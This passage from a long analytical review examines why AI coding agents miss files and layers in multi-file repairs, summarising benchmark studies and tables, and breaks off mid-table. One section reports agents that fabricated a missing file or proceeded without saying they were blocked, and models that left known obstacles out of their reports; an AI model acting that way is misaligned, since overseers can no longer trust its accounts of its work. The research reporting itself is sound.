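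The choice of denominator does not explain the gap. The gap widens when localization errors are divided by all runs instead of only failed runs, because the agents with the fewest localization errors also solved the most tasks.

**Files, functions and lines.** Agents' edits match the correct patch much more closely when only files are compared. Of the 177 unresolved tasks in Al Mamun and Uddin's breakdown, only 10.7% had the wrong files. Another 44.6% had the wrong functions, and 26.6% had the wrong lines. The remaining 18.1% had the right location but a bad patch.

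The figures for functions and lines are hard to interpret. The line check compares the first changed statement in each patch and generally requires the two to be within five lines of each other, with some allowance for similar statements a little further apart. A correct fix elsewhere in the file would fail this check. The breakdown covers only unresolved tasks, so it does not show how many of the 102 successful patches would also have failed. In one case, though, Agentless produced a correct patch after the researchers replaced a wrong line number with the right one, so at least one of these errors did cause a failure.

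In the Agentless harness, the model cannot recover from even a small search error, because one stage passes on three files, the next passes on three functions, and the model has no way to search again. Some of the function errors were formatting problems. In one SymPy task, the model named the correct function, but Agentless could not parse the answer because the model had put the file and the function on one line. An agent that runs its own commands would have opened the function.

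Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that the harness matters, because they compared three harnesses with the same model. Localization errors occurred in 51.3% of the tasks that Agentless failed. In about half of the tasks that the two agents with free search failed, something went wrong later, as they tested and revised their patches. Even so, localization errors made up about 40% of these two agents' failures on easy tasks.

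Two studies can classify the same failure differently. Jiang and colleagues use the localization label for agents that find the main place but miss others. Liu and colleagues use it mainly for agents that look in the wrong place, and they classify a missed subclass or related component as an incomplete repair.

The two studies also classify failures caused by misleading bug reports differently. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the report proposed a detailed but incorrect solution, and the agent followed it to the wrong file. Liu and colleagues call this a localization error. Jiang and colleagues count distraction by hints, which they found in 27 runs, as a misunderstanding of the problem. If the agent also went to the wrong place in all 27 runs, counting them as localization errors would raise that category's share from 7% to 18%.

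Another example suggests that 7% is a low estimate. The task was to let the astronomy library Astropy write tables with extra header rows and read them back. Claude changed the method that writes the tables but not the one that reads them. Jiang and colleagues labelled this incomplete logic, although the reference patch adds code in a place that Claude didn't change. Their localization label applies only if the agent neither inspected nor changed the place, so it also excludes cases where an agent reads a file and wrongly leaves it unchanged.

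The 8.7% from Liang and colleagues is even less informative, because their pipeline assigns the label from signals such as test results and does not compare locations. Their largest category is "patch quality" (75.7% of failures), which applies when the expected tests run and at least one fails. An edit to the wrong file would usually have that result. The tasks may also have made localization easier than usual, because they exclude large changes and a language model could write the task descriptions from summaries of the correct patch.

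Newer models are probably better at finding the right file. The three in Jiang and colleagues' study are more recent than most of those behind the higher figures, and current agents are stronger still. But no study here compares old and new models using the same definition and harness, so the size of the improvement is unknown. When agents search freely, going to an entirely wrong file now seems to cause only a minority of failures. Missing one of several necessary places may be considerably more common than 7%.

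### The right file without the right lines

An agent can open the right file without seeing the code it needs. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) measures what agents read on 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages, with 272 of the tasks in JavaScript or TypeScript. Experienced developers started from each reference patch and traced the functions, classes and variables that someone would need to see to write it. They checked whether GPT-5 could produce a working patch from that code alone, and a second developer removed anything that seemed unnecessary.

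This standard depends less on which patch is chosen than a comparison of edits does. For each of 82 tasks, the researchers traced the necessary code for two different patches that both passed the tests. The two sets of code overlapped by 95% on average, measured as the code they shared divided by all the code in either set.

Four models attempted a subset of 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved |
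|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 61% | 30% | 47% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 40% | 49% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 31% | 53% | 36% |

Devstral found almost as many of the necessary files as GPT-5 but only two thirds as many of the necessary lines. The two models with the highest line recall also solved the most tasks, although they read more irrelevant code. With only four models, this link could easily reflect general ability rather than an effect of reading more. The tasks are harder than usual because the benchmark favours tasks that few agents had solved and tasks with changes scattered across the repository.

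More elaborate harnesses did not reliably help. Across five harnesses running GPT-5, file recall ranged from 61% to 73% and the share of tasks solved from 45% to 51%. Agentless scored lowest on both measures. Mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, had the highest F1 scores for files and blocks.

**Code that agents find and do not use.** Before submitting a patch, each agent also had to list the code it considered essential. *CONTEXTBENCH* reports a "usage drop", which measures how much of the retrieved code goes unused. It was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. The two weaker models, Gemini and Devstral, found fewer of the necessary lines and also used less of what they found.

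This is the closest these comparisons come to measuring context loss. In the shop, an example would be an agent that reads the schema at step 3 and submits a patch at step 25 that omits it. But the measure can't distinguish an agent that forgot the schema from one that remembered it and wrongly decided it needed no change. Some of the drop may also come from code that influenced the patch but that the agent left off its list.

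The same data give another reason to doubt that re-reading is a sign of context loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept returning to files it had already opened, which the IDE-Bench rule for Context Loss penalises. This re-reading gave it the highest redundancy of the four models (0.71), but it also solved the most tasks.

The benchmark SWE-Explore tests only how agents search code. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, it has 848 tasks from 203 projects, with 547 tasks in Python. An agent reads a bug report and returns a ranked list of the code sections it considers relevant. The correct answer comes from at least two successful repairs of the same bug by strong models. Code that several of these models read before fixing the bug counts as important, and the researchers checked each region by hand.

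General agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands usually listed the right file, but their lists covered only 14–19% of the important lines. The pattern was the same for one agent run with six models. CoSIL, a research system that follows the links between parts of the code, covered many more lines.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model between 0% and 100% of the important regions and asked it to repair the bug. On the easier tasks, repairs mostly failed when the model saw less than half of these regions, and the success rate jumped as the share rose from 50% to 75%. Adding irrelevant code did little harm once the model had the important code. On harder tasks, extra context made less difference.

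The agents' lists covered only 14–19% of the important lines, yet strong agents had solved every task in the benchmark at least twice. Agents that saw so few of the important lines should rarely fix anything, so they probably list a few key lines when asked but read far more when writing a patch. The low coverage is therefore good evidence that agents are bad at naming all the relevant code in advance, but weaker evidence that they fail to read it during a repair.

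The threshold is more relevant to layered applications. The experiment suggests that an agent will usually fail if a change depends on code in four layers and it has seen only one or two, and that reading some unnecessary files while looking for the others does little harm. This agrees only partly with Wang and Meng's results for security repairs, in which a model did worse with more code even when the code fitted in its context window. Their prompts contained much more irrelevant code.

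### Changes needed in several places

Liu and colleagues compared OpenHands, Agentless and a simple harness from Anthropic, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each solved 55–58% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks for which the reference patch changes a single file. When the patch changes several files, OpenHands solved 25.3% of tasks, Agentless 18.3% and Anthropic's harness 11.3%. These rates imply that 71 of the 500 tasks involve several files and that the tools solved 18, 13 and 8 of them.

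Every tool succeeds much less often on bugs that require changes in several files than on bugs that require changes in one. This doesn't show that the number of files causes the failures, since multi-file bugs are often harder in other ways too. The differences between the tools on multi-file bugs are based on only a few successes each.

Only 6 of Agentless's 497 patches changed more than one file. It still passed the tests on 13 tasks whose reference patches changed several files, 12 of them with a single-file patch. In those 12 cases, either the other changes in the reference patch were unnecessary or the tests did not check their effects. Similarly, the coupon rule in the shop's page could pass a browser test.

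These numbers also help to interpret *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, which examined 228 failures from the same OpenHands runs. In 85 of them, the patch left out at least one reference file, either because the agent edited the wrong place or because its edits were incomplete. OpenHands failed 53 of the 71 tasks with several reference files, so at least 32 of the 85 failures must come from tasks with only one. In those 32, or 14% of all the failures, the agent did not change the one file that the developers had changed. In the other 53, it could always have changed some of the reference files and missed others.

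This may explain a puzzling result in the study. The agents missed files more often on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were carefully checked, than on the rougher SWE-bench Lite, where the rate in failed runs was 19–28%. The paper suggests that clearer tasks might expose weaknesses in the agents. A simpler explanation is that SWE-bench Lite includes only tasks whose reference patch changes one file, so an agent cannot miss a second one. The OpenHands results fit this explanation. If all 53 of its failures on Verified tasks with several files involved a missed file, the rate for its remaining failures there would be 18% (32 of 175), close to its 20% on Lite.

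In Jiang and colleagues' example of the database constraints, the agents knew what to change but missed one of the places that needed the change. The PostgreSQL class they overlooked has the same base class as the ones they found, so searching the whole repository for the base class's name would have turned it up. The agents stopped searching after updating the module they were in, and Jiang and colleagues report that they consistently missed this class. With nine attempts per task, this task could account for as many as nine of the 17 localization failures, so the 7% may depend heavily on which 100 tasks the researchers drew.

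In one way, the delivery note would be harder to trace than the constraint classes, which are parallel versions of the same thing and need nearly the same edit. The shop's page, route, service and schema each need a different edit, and none of them contains `deliveryNote` to search for before the change. But an agent could find all four places by following an existing field, such as the delivery address, from the page to the database.

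The closest direct case of a missed layer comes from a test by Wespiser in April 2026. The agent was given the exact files, but it edited only the model and service code and never changed the HTTP handler, the function that receives the request. It apparently failed to see that the handler also needed a change, since it already knew where the handler was. The test does not show how often agents miss a layer that has been pointed out to them, or whether this agent would have missed an equally necessary change within a single layer.

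### Why SWE-bench says little about layers

Most of the figures above come from SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Lite, and neither is a good test of work across layers. On Verified, only 71 of the 500 reference patches (14%) change more than one file, so an agent can score well overall even if it regularly misses the second or third place that a change requires.

The web framework Django accounts for 231 of the benchmark's tasks (46%), but these tasks change the framework itself, for example how it represents a database constraint or which headers its development server sends. A developer building a shop with Django would rarely edit this code. They would usually work on the shop's own pages, routes and data models, and the contracts between these are specific to that shop. Of the remaining tasks, one comes from the web framework Flask and eight from Requests, a library for sending HTTP requests.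 Most of the others come from libraries for mathematics, plotting, documentation and scientific data.

Django does have internal layers, and the `MultiValueField` case shows an agent confusing two of them, form validation and HTML display. Such cases are useful as examples, but they have two further drawbacks as a basis for estimating how often agents edit the wrong layer of an application. Django is popular and old, so models have probably seen much of its code in training, and its names are unusually descriptive. Al Mamun and Uddin's search failed to retrieve the correct file at all in only 4 of 114 Django tasks, compared with 10 of 77 SymPy tasks. They attribute the difference to vocabulary, because Django's file and class names resemble the words people use in bug reports, while SymPy users describe a wrong formula whose cause lies in some low-level algebra file.

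In several of the SymPy failures, as with the missing discount, the faulty file does not contain the words in the bug report. The search usually reached the right directory but not the right file. It is unclear whether a typical company's web application is more like Django or SymPy in this respect.

Researchers could answer the question about layers with existing methods. Yao and colleagues collected 200 web applications with real bugs and reference patches. Researchers could label each file changed in those patches as page, route, service or database code, then compare the labels with the agents' edits in successful and failed runs. This would show how often agents miss a layer and whether missing one is linked to failure.

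## Experiments that spread code over more files

Even that comparison could not rule out that bugs crossing several layers are harder for other reasons. In *REPOMIRAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by keeping the bugs the same and changing only the layout of the code. They rearranged the repositories of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks so that the relevant code was spread over more files but the program behaved as before.

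The original tasks seldom require agents to open many files. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved, and at most three in 88.0%.

### How the rearrangement works

A Python file normally names the modules it uses, as in `from copy import deepcopy`. Li and colleagues replace such a line with an import from a proxy file, which only passes on what it imports from the next file in a four-layer chain. Only the end of the chain leads to the real module. One Django file, for example, then contains the line `from proxy_4n108 import dep_ko4r22 as _lll_reit`, and an agent has to follow the chain to learn what `_lll_reit` does.

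They also hide the file that the agent needs to change. In one task, `boundfield.py` was renamed `matrix_echo_glyph_mk46.py`. A new `boundfield` directory replaced it, with an `__init__.py` that loads the renamed file, so the rest of Django could still import the module under its usual name. The decoys nearby are near-copies of the real file with small changes, such as a reversed condition. The program never runs them, so editing one has no effect.

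Finally, they move constants out of the code and into JSON files, with up to three values in each. The program loads these files, merges them and looks up each value by a key. An agent that sees only the key has to open another file to learn the value.

Li and colleagues checked each rearranged repository by running the tests that had passed before. They also applied the reference patch, rearranged the patched code and confirmed that the tests for the bug now passed.

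The shop has rough counterparts to all three changes. This is only an analogy, because the experiment used Python libraries and was not designed to imitate the layers of a web application.

| Change to the repository | Loosely similar situation in the shop |
|---|---|
| Imports pass through four proxy files | The page's request passes through a route and a controller before it reaches the service |
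| A wrapper loads the real file, which has decoys around it | `services/order/index.js` loads the order service, and someone has left an old copy in the same folder |
| JSON files hold the constants | A settings file holds the delivery charge that the service adds |

The import chains are the weakest match for the shop. Each layer of the shop does some work and has a meaningful name, while a proxy file only forwards an import. The chains also lead only to modules that don't depend on the repository's layout, such as Python's `json` and `re`, so they never hide a link between two parts of the repository, which is what an agent needs to find in a layered application.

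### Fewer repairs, more files opened

Eight models attempted the original and rearranged tasks in mini-SWE-agent, with at most 250 steps.

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, rearranged | Files opened, original | Files opened, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 17.3 | 24.9 |
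| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 52.0% | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% | 4.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 53.4% | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Average | 66.8% | 49.8% | 4.77 | 13.24 |

Every model's success rate fell by between 12.0 and 26.6 percentage points. Each of the three changes lowered success on its own, and all three together lowered it further. An earlier version of the study, also called *RepoMirage*, found a steeper fall for the older GPT-4o, which went from solving 32.91% of 158 tasks to 7.59%.

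The rise in files opened is harder to interpret. Some of it is unavoidable because the rearrangement creates wrappers and JSON files that even a perfect agent may need to read. Gemini also opened 17 files per task before the rearrangement, which raises the original average. Without Gemini, the average goes from 3.0 to 11.6, nearly a fourfold increase. Models that opened more files did not reliably lose fewer points. Qwen3-Coder-Next opened the most files and lost the most points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the fewest and lost the least. But GPT-4.1 opened about as many files as Claude and lost 20 points.

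Another possible reason for the 17-point average loss is that the new file names are unfamiliar. A model that remembers Django's file names from training loses that advantage when `boundfield.py` becomes `matrix_echo_glyph_mk46.py`.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of familiarity on the same benchmark with the same harness. They renamed files, classes and functions, reordered and rewrote code near the fix, and reworded the bug reports, but did not spread the code over more files. Success rates still fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Renaming had the largest effect, and lowered success rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models for which they tested it separately. In the two models they analysed in detail, more than 80% of the additional actions were exploration. One Django repair took 217 actions instead of 37 and ended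 in the same patch.

If familiarity is the cause, the same changes should do little harm on issues that a model can't have seen. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 newer issues (17.27%) both with and without the changes. This supports the explanation only weakly, because a loss in the same proportion as on the older benchmark would have meant only four or five fewer solved issues.

Smaller changes to the code hurt agents' performance less. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote code inside existing files, for example by swapping the branches of an `if` statement or adding code that never runs. Success fell by at most 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Claude Code and Codex kept their accuracy under similar rewrites but tended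 to explore more, according to *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*.

The average loss of 17 points is larger than any of these. Spreading code over more files therefore probably does some harm by itself, although the decoys could account for much of the difference. Subtracting one study's losses from another's would not give a reliable estimate of that harm, because the models differ.

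### Four tasks about structure

Li and colleagues also turned the rearranged repositories into a second benchmark. They assigned each of the 500 original tasks to one of four types:

| Task type | What the agent has to do | Number of tasks | Original repair solved | New task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-file repair | Fix the original bug, where the reference patch changes several files | 70 | 35% | 18% |
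| Chain completion | Restore missing proxy files in the middle of import chains | 144 | 73% | 17% |
| Target identification | Reconnect a wrapper to the real file and not to a decoy | 142 | 72% | 28% |
| Constant recovery | Restore keys deleted from the JSON files by working out how the code uses each value | 144 | 71% | 34% |

The eight models solved 25.3% of these tasks on average. Li and colleagues present this as a decline from 66.8%, but only the multi-file repairs are a harder version of the original task. In the other three types, the agent solves a puzzle about a structure that the researchers invented instead of fixing the bug.

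The puzzles also test a narrower skill than finding the right place to edit, because the prompt lists the files that the agent may change and a checker rejects changes to any others. An agent could make the program work by importing `json` directly in the file that needs it, but it would fail chain completion because it had not restored the proxy.

The scores also don't seem to predict how well a model repairs code spread over several files. MiniMax-M2.7 did best of the eight models on the rearranged repairs, at 65.4%, but solved only 14.8% of the tasks in the second benchmark. On constant recovery it scored 6.25%, compared with Gemini's 71.5%. Li and colleagues take such mismatches as evidence that ordinary repair benchmarks miss an important ability. But if the puzzles measured an ability needed for the rearranged repairs, MiniMax should have done badly on those repairs too.

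The multi-file repairs are more relevant to layered applications. Their success rate and the rate for all repairs both fell by 17 percentage points, but this halved the multi-file rate and cut the overall rate by only a quarter. Whether spreading the code does more harm when a bug needs several edits therefore depends on whether the drop is measured in relative or absolute terms, and 70 multi-file tasks are too few to settle the question.

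### Exploration drift

To see how agents behaved in the rearranged repositories, Li and colleagues classified their actions as exploring (searching or reading), editing or testing. They then calculated how often one kind of action directly followed another:

$$p_{a \to b} = \frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ directly follows } a}{\text{number of times any action directly follows } a}$$

Suppose that an agent repairs the same bug in the original repository and in the rearranged one. These invented counts show what it does after each exploring step:

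| Next action | Original repository | Rearranged repository |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 6 | 26 |
| Edit | 3 | 2 |
| Test | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 30 |

The share of exploration steps followed by more exploration rises from 60% (6 of 10) to 87% (26 of 30), and the share followed directly by an edit falls from 30% to 7%. The agent stops exploring four times in each run, so its average unbroken stretch of exploration grows from 2.5 steps to 7.5.

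Li and colleagues call this shift exploration drift. Both models they analysed, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, showed it and also spent a larger share of their steps exploring before the first edit. The drift appeared in both the repairs and the second benchmark, so the unfamiliar puzzles cannot be its only cause.

They conclude that the agents read widely but fail to organise what they read into a basis for an edit. The drift is consistent with this, but it would also appear in an agent that made no mistakes. If a repair now requires reading a wrapper, a renamed file and two JSON files, one exploring step will follow another more often even when each is useful. The long stretches labelled Infinite Exploration in IDE-Bench's Java application are ambiguous in the same way, and comparing solved and failed runs of the same task would help there too.

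Exploration drift is also broader than an exploration loop, because an agent that drifts may only take longer to reach an edit, as in the Django repair with 217 actions.

### What the hints gave away

Li and colleagues tested their explanation by describing the structure to the agents in advance. If the obstacle was working out how the files fit together, a description should help. Some of the gains were very large:

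| Model and task type | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, chain completion | 11.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5, target identification | 35.9% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5, constant recovery | 36.8% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, target identification | 59.9% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, constant recovery | 57.6% | 85.4% |

The hint was the same for every repository, apart from the task itself. According to the hint, someone had deliberately altered the code, real files had new names and some similar files were decoys. It described files beginning with `proxy_` as forming a four-layer chain to a Python library, and files beginning with `dependency_` as holding constants. It did not identify the real file among the decoys, the missing link in a chain or the key for any value.

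In chain completion, the general rule gives the agent a large part of the answer. If the agent knows that every chain has four layers and ends at a library, it can look at the files on either side of the gap, or at an intact chain, and write the missing import. Without the rule, it first has to realise that the strange names belong to a deliberate system. In target identification, the agent still has to tell the real file from its near-copies after reading the hint, and GPT-5 gained only 25 points, compared with 71 in chain completion.

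The hints therefore show that these agents could do much more of the work once they knew how the repository was organised. The agents may have already read enough to work this out and failed to do so, or they may never have read enough. The hints would help equally in either case. One way to tell which happened would be to give agents the relevant files in full, without the description, and see whether they still failed.

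### Writing down the structure before editing

A developer working on a real application rarely has such a description, so Li and colleagues built RepoAnchor, in which one agent writes the description for another. The first agent must not attempt the task. It finds the relevant directory, reads the files, runs small checks to see which code the program loads, and writes a summary in `INSTRUCTION.md`. The summary lists each file's role, the files that use it, the evidence for these relations and anything still uncertain. A second agent receives the summary with the task, checks the uncertain points and makes the edits.

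In the `boundfield.py` task, the developers wanted Django's form code to read values through the `BoundField` class. The first agent recorded which renamed files contained the form code and `BoundField`, how the two were connected, and which wrappers loaded those files. The second agent could start from these findings instead of tracing the wrappers again.

RepoAnchor raised the success rate on all four task types for all four models that Li and colleagues tested. It helped more than the hints did on multi-file repairs, which is encouraging because those tasks require a real fix and the agent produced the summary itself.

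But besides changing the order of the work, RepoAnchor adds an exploratory run and a warning in the first agent's prompt not to trust file names or "other surface patterns", which is useful advice in a repository full of decoys. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same warning and the same number of extra steps.

The benefit may also be much smaller in ordinary code. GitHub Next's *Repo Mind*, which supplies repository context to the Copilot coding agent, raised success on SWE-Bench Pro only from 44.97% to 46.09%. Its gains were larger earlier in the project, when the underlying models were weaker.

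### From artificial files to real layers

The rearranged repositories are a stress test, and the harm is probably smaller in a normal application. Developers leave old copies of files behind, but they seldom surround a file with near-copies designed to mislead. They also give files descriptive names. Agents may also react to the artificiality itself. When Mahmud and colleagues inserted decoy code into too many files, agents often noticed and restored the original repository with Git.

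The simple harness could exaggerate the harm too, since mini-SWE-agent has no tool for following references between files. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) tested agents on 100 Python tasks that each involved several files. Agents given context based on the code's structure succeeded 9.5 percentage points more often on average than agents with only text search and shell commands. However, Mahmud and colleagues found that mini-SWE-agent's performance tended to drop less under their rewrites than that of OpenCode, a fuller harness.

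Dividing code into more pieces in an ordinary way does not seem to cause comparable losses. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared cleaner and messier versions of six Java and Python repositories with the same behaviour. On 13 tasks in areas of dense code, the cleaner versions spread the logic over more and smaller units. Claude Code opened 11.2% more files there but passed almost exactly the same share of tests. In one of the study's tasks, splitting two huge functions into named helpers cut input tokens by 35%, because the agent could search for the helper it needed. (Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which makes the tool that they used to measure cleanliness.)

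Writing new code to a prescribed architecture may be harder. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) added architectural requirements to the server programs agents had to write. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this caused an average loss of 30 points across 80 tasks and seven models. However, each added requirement is also another way to fail, so the loss does not measure how hard it is to find code in several layers.

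The closest comparison in a real web application is Sagenschneider (2026), *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*. Claude Opus 4.8 added or revised 60 business rules, one after another, on a single endpoint of a Java application for a veterinary clinic. In one version, the endpoint was a controller method in the web framework Spring. In the other, built with OfficeFloor, each rule was a separate function, and a configuration file connected the functions. Sagenschneider repeated the sequence ten times for each version under each of five sets of working conditions, making 6,000 changes in total.

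In both versions, the new rule passed its own tests at least 98% of the time over the last 12 changes in each sequence, but the agent often broke earlier rules. When it received only the change request, the whole application passed its tests after 27% of these late changes in the Spring version and 33% in the OfficeFloor version. These rates varied so much between runs that the difference means little. Spreading the rules out had a clearer effect on cost and time, with each change in the OfficeFloor version costing 15 cents more and taking 48 seconds longer on average.

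Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor, so would not have wanted to find a higher cost. The higher cost may partly reflect the model's greater familiarity with Spring, which is much more widely used. The study uses only one codebase for each design, and all the rules are on the server, so it does not test the contracts between page, server and database. Within those limits, dividing the logic among many connected functions made the agent slower but did not clearly make it fail more often.

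## Experiments that withhold facts or lengthen the context

An agent that opens more files also builds up a longer history, so the results of the experiments with rearranged code have two possible explanations. The agents may have had too much text in their context, or they may have lacked a fact they needed. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tried to separate these explanations by removing facts from some runs and adding irrelevant text to others. Nearly all the measurable harm came from missing facts. Other experiments have found that longer input is harmful, but differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement.

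### Counting the facts an edit lacks

An agent can get a fact from its recent context, because it read a file or the harness supplied the text, or from what the model learned in training. Mohammadi and colleagues call the number of required facts that neither source provides "coherence debt". For an edit *e*, it is

$$D(e) = |\,C(e) \setminus (R \cup K)\,|$$

Here *C(e)* is the set of facts the edit requires, *R* is the set of facts in the agent's context when it writes the edit, and *K* is the set of facts the model learned in training. The formula counts the facts in *C(e)* that are in neither *R* nor *K*.

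To repair the shop's service, an agent needs to know three facts: the service builds a new object without the discount, the database stores the value as `discount`, and the page reads it as `discount`.

| When the agent edits the service | Missing facts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It has the service, schema and page in its context | 0 | Correct repair |
| It never opened the page | 1 | It has to guess the name the page uses |
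| It read the page, but compaction removed the name | 1 | It has to guess the name the page uses |
| The page is still in its context, but it writes `discountAmount` | 0 | Wrong repair |

The model cannot have learned this shop's field names in training, but it would probably guess `discount` correctly because the name is so obvious. It would be unlikely to guess a less obvious name, such as `promoAdj`.

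The last two rows are both context loss as defined at the start, but the formula detects only the first of them. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that having every fact does not guarantee a correct edit. The set of required facts also depends on the repair. For example, the coupon rule in the page needs no facts about the service.

### Removing facts one at a time

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the formula at its extremes by inventing four software libraries, in Rust, Go, Python and JavaScript, and asking models to update code from version 1 to version 2. Without the files, the rules or any tools, none of the 154 runs met any of the 12 requirements. With the rules and source files in the prompt, 299 of 300 runs met at least nine requirements, and 213 met all 12. Both results are unsurprising, since a model can't follow the rules of an invented library without seeing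 them.

Another experiment used a real library, Pydantic, which checks the structure of data in Python programs. The task was to move two FastAPI applications to version 2 of Pydantic. Again without files, 32 of 36 runs passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When Mohammadi and colleagues renamed the library's classes and functions, 66 of 70 runs passed the same 24 tests, even though the runs came from seven models. The passing tests covered ordinary application code, and the failures involved the renamed rules for validation and settings. A web developer's agent is in a similar position, since its training may have covered Express or FastAPI but not the application's own names and contracts.

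The main experiment used eight groups of three Python files. Each group depended on a secret number in a separate file, and four tests checked the group's results. Mohammadi and colleagues removed the number from some of the groups, either by deleting its file or by replacing the contents with a stub of the same length. They also hid the tests, which would have given the numbers away. Each cell in the two median rows comes from six runs:

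| Numbers withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted tests passed | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Median, stub in place of the number | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Median, file deleted | – | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Mean in a separate set of 30 runs | 32.0 | 24.0 | 16.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

The fit is very close, but much of it follows from the design. An agent cannot guess a random number, and the groups do not depend on each other, so an agent that does everything else correctly must lose exactly four tests per missing number. The experiment shows that the agents did everything else correctly and didn't break the intact groups or give up on them.

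Mohammadi and colleagues chose the affected groups at random because, if the broken groups had all come first, an agent working in order might have concluded after two that the rest were broken too and given up.

The damage from a missing fact would also spread further in a layered application. If an agent does not know what name the login middleware uses to store the customer's identity, every route that needs the identity can fail. A count of missing facts would give that name the same weight as the label on one button.

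### What agents do without a fact

With all eight numbers missing, no correct migration was possible. A useful agent would say so, but only some did:

| Model and harness | Runs | Reported being blocked | Created the missing file | Otherwise went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
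| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, OpenCode | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The four Claude models used the same harness, so the differences among them probably come from the models, although eight runs each is a small sample. A further 96 runs with Haiku gave a similar rate of 13.5%. The two zeros are harder to interpret because both the model and the harness changed. OpenCode also had trouble with the isolated folders in a related test, searching the surrounding repository for a task file that was in its own folder.

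An agent that invents a value leaves a misleading log. It may create the missing file and then read it back, which looks like normal research. Mohammadi and colleagues measured whether agents had read the necessary files, but their measure initially gave a perfect score to runs in which none of the facts existed. They corrected it by ignoring files that the agent had written.

An agent that lacks a fact can also appear to be stuck in an exploration loop. Reads of the withheld files rose from 5.5 to 10 to 13 as more numbers were withheld, perhaps partly because there were more such files to look for. Some agents that keep searching may be looking for something the repository does not contain, such as an undocumented response from another company's payment service. In that case, asking the developer would help, but searching for longer would not.

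Newer models still have the reporting problem. OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that in two tests both new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card describes these as "known obstacles", so the models had apparently noticed them but left them out of their reports. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. Whether an agent reports a missing fact may therefore depend partly on its instructions, and GPT-5 might have scored higher than zero out of eight with different ones.

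### Facts far from the edit

If long input were the main problem, a fact should become less useful as more text separates it from the edit. Mohammadi and colleagues put a required number in the prompt, followed by irrelevant text and then the instruction that used the number.

| Model | Number withheld | Number supplied | Greatest distance tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, with tools | 0 of 24 solved | 24 of 24 at every distance | 128,000 characters |
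| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, no tools | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 at every distance | 200,000 characters |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, no tools | 2 of 192 | 192 of 192 at every distance | 200,000 characters |

Every success rate was 100% when the number was supplied, so the task was too easy to reveal a small effect. A harder version required arithmetic on the number. Qwen solved only 8% to 19% of these tasks, and its success rate did not fall steadily with distance and was highest at 32,000 characters. This is weak evidence against an effect of distance, because Qwen was already failing more than 80% of the tasks for other reasons and had little room to get worse.

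The distances are also given in characters, which makes them sound longer than they are. At roughly four characters per token, 128,000 characters is about 32,000 tokens, well within the context window of any current coding agent.

A second test used a much longer history. A document stated sixteen engineering rules once, and the agent then received up to 96 unrelated programming tasks, each revealed only after it finished the previous one. Across seven runs, the agent followed every rule in every task and never reopened the document, while its context grew to about 140,000 tokens. This is good evidence that an agent does not always forget instructions over a long session.

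The test is weaker evidence about hard cases. A program could check each rule from the form of the code, so the rules were probably simple to apply. Every file the agent had already written followed the rules, so those files may have served as reminders. The test also never removed the rules from the context. Mohammadi and colleagues say that they never produced a run long enough to lose a fact, so their experiments don't show what effects compaction has.

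### Irrelevant code, repeated text and divided work

The effect of irrelevant material seemed to depend on where it was. Mohammadi and colleagues added some to the Pydantic migration, this time with agents that could read and edit the files:

| Version of the repository | Claude Code | Codex |
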